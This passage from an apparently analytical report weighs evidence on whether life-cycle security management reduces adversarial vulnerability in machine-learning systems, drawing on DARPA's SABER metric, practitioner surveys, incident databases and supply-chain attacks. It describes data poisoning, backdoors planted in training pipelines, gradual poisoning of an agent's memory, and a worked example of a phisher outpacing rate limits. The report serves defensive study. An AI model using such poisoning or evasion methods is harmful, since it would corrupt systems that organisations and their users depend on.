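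Suppose the attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 kilometres an hour to 10, so P is 0.5, and that T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the team later prepares the same attack in half the time, T falls to 0.2 and R rises to 3.0. This meets the 20% target even though the vehicle is no easier to slow down.

A rise in R therefore shows that the attackers have improved. It doesn't show whether life-cycle security protects the vehicle, because the design doesn't compare vehicles built with and without it. DARPA could test this by having the same red team attack a vehicle before and after its developers add a set of controls.

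SABER doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

Civilian exercises could produce better evidence. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government pay expert teams to attack isolated copies of AI developers' training systems. The attackers would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, and lose some of these advantages in each later round. If they could plant a backdoor only with write access to the data store, that would be good evidence for restricting access. The paper says it is unclear how to run such an exercise for the poisoning of pre-training data.

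Most red teams don't examine the life cycle. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that current exercises focus on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and their surroundings interact. They propose separate exercises for the model and for the whole development process.

### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems mostly measure awareness. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. With only 12 people and six comparisons, the link with cybersecurity could easily be due to chance.

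Kakkad and colleagues also summarise larger interview studies. In a study of 28 organisations, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In another, with 72 participants, awareness of security threats was low because practitioners prioritised making their systems work. These findings suggest that many systems are unmanaged, but they don't show that attacks on those systems succeed more often.

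*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that companies' lack of concern may be justified because they give outsiders little access to their models. If so, a neglected model inside a factory could be safer than a carefully managed one that anyone can query. A fair comparison of managed and neglected models has to account for differences in outside access.

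Surveying companies about both their security measures and their incidents may not show whether the measures work. The questionnaire in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) included questions on whether anyone had circumvented the respondent's AI systems and on which measures the organisation used, such as security testing and incident response. But a company may adopt these measures because it was attacked, and a company that doesn't monitor its systems may not know that it was attacked. Both effects would make the measures look useless or even harmful.

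### Incident collections

Collections of AI incidents have the same problem, and few of them concentrate on security. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compare nine collections in a table that they have since updated. Four of them are:

| Collection | Entries in July 2026 | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident monitor | More than 16,600 | Media reports and research papers |
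| Huntr | More than 2,300 | Flaws submitted by registered users |
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,500 | Media reports and research papers |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Anonymous reports |

The largest incident collections also include cases with no attacker, such as a system discriminating against people. Most rely on media reports rather than reports from the organisations involved, so they probably miss attacks that companies handled quietly.

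Incident totals can't show whether systems are getting safer. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reports 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to the end of 2024, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports 1,366 by March 2026. The total rose by about 21%, but AI use also grew over those 15 months, and nobody counts the systems that had no incident.

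Even a count of reported attacks by type of company could mislead, because companies with good monitoring detect more of the attacks they suffer. Suppose 100 companies with good monitoring suffer two successful attacks each in a year and detect 80% of them, while 100 companies without it suffer four each and detect 20%. The first group would report 160 attacks and the second 80. The companies with good monitoring would appear twice as vulnerable, although they suffered half as many successful attacks.

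Mandatory reporting should help, but companies may not keep logs long enough to investigate a slow attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. If an attacker poisons an AI agent's memory a little at a time, the company may delete the earliest logs before anyone discovers the attack.

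Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks, which are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks on a model. Controls on logins and packages are therefore likely to prevent more incidents today than adversarial training is. This could change if defenders block the cheaper attacks, or if AI agents make attacks on models cheaper.

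### Evidence from ordinary software

Secure development of ordinary software has a longer record. Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle, which includes threat modelling and security testing, mandatory in 2004, and later published vulnerability counts for products released before and after the change. Windows XP had 119 disclosed vulnerabilities in its first year, and its successor, Vista, had 66. For the database program SQL Server, the count in the first three years after release fell from 34 for the 2000 version to 3 for the 2005 version.

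These are Microsoft's own figures, and the process wasn't the only thing that changed between versions. The number of disclosed flaws also depends on how many people search for them. A program with fewer known flaws may still be easy to attack, since an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw.

Google reduced a whole class of mistakes in Android by writing much of its new code in languages such as Rust, which block most errors in how a program uses memory. These errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The safetensors format similarly guards against malicious code in model files.

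The British government says that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme, which include prompt updates and restricted access, make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. This is close to the comparison of incidents that machine learning lacks. But organisations that join the scheme may have been more careful to begin with, so the controls probably don't account for the whole difference.

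How much of this evidence applies to machine learning depends on the attack. A server that trains models has the same kinds of flaws as any other server, so the evidence applies to it almost directly. It applies less well to poisoning, where the harmful input may be an ordinary user report that the system is supposed to accept. It hardly applies to evasion, because nobody can count the remaining weaknesses in a model or remove one without affecting others.

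### Pipeline flaws

The case for life-cycle management is strongest for familiar flaws that have specific fixes. Developers encounter these flaws often enough that *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) built a detailed classification from 753 of their posts on Hugging Face and GitHub. Requiring a login for Ray would have stopped both waves of ShadowRay attacks, and pinning package versions protected many LiteLLM users.

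LiteLLM is also the best evidence against the claim that life-cycle management reduces adversarial vulnerability, because its rebuilt release pipeline still published an attacker's malware in October. Central platforms can also make a stolen login more damaging. And after an attack has happened, it is easy to name the control that would have stopped it.

One company's failure doesn't outweigh the evidence from ordinary software, particularly since the October attack depended on an old key that nobody had revoked. Life-cycle management very probably reduces this kind of vulnerability if staff apply the controls, including during urgent releases, but nobody has measured by how much for machine-learning pipelines.

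### Poisoning

An attacker can poison a model only through its data, code or files, and a managed pipeline can restrict and record changes to all three. In the SecMLOps experiment, poisoning raised the miss rate by 11.8 percentage points without defences and by 1.4 with them. Good records also reduce the harm from an attack by helping a company remove the poisoned data and retrain sooner. If poisoned reports let through 2,000 fake invoices a day, a company that does this within a day delivers 2,000, while one that takes two weeks delivers 28,000.

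However, the experiment tested only crude poisoning, in which labels were changed at random. Carefully crafted examples can pass the usual data filters, and a few hundred may be enough to corrupt a model even when the training set is huge. Retraining a phishing filter weekly also gives a phisher 52 chances a year to corrupt it with false reports, a risk that doesn't exist if the filter is never retrained.

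Whether life-cycle management reduces adversarial vulnerability depends on what it is compared with. A phishing filter with account limits, provenance records and a trusted reference set should be considerably harder to poison than one that retrains every week on unchecked reports. It may be easier to poison than a filter that never retrains, although that filter will soon miss so much new phishing that attackers won't need to poison it.

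### Evasion

The SecMLOps experiment and the earlier work on adversarial training both show that defenders can make evasion harder. Life-cycle management can also limit the number of attempts and speed up the response once an attack gets through. Automated retraining, as at Sangfor, is an example of faster response, which reduces what a phisher gains from a successful message if it works for one day instead of four.

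The SecMLOps experiment didn't include adaptive attacks, which defeat most published defences. Retraining can also reintroduce vulnerabilities that had been fixed in an earlier model. Nobody has shown that an organisation with a complete set of life-cycle controls resists a capable, adaptive attacker better than one that just uses a good model and limits access to it.

The likely benefit is a delay, which attackers with more resources can avoid. If a mail server limits each new sender to 20 attempts a day, and adversarial training raises the number of attempts a phisher needs from 300 to 1,200, a phisher with one sender will need 60 days instead of 15. By then the company will have replaced the filter several times. But a phisher with 60 senders can make all 1,200 attempts in one day.
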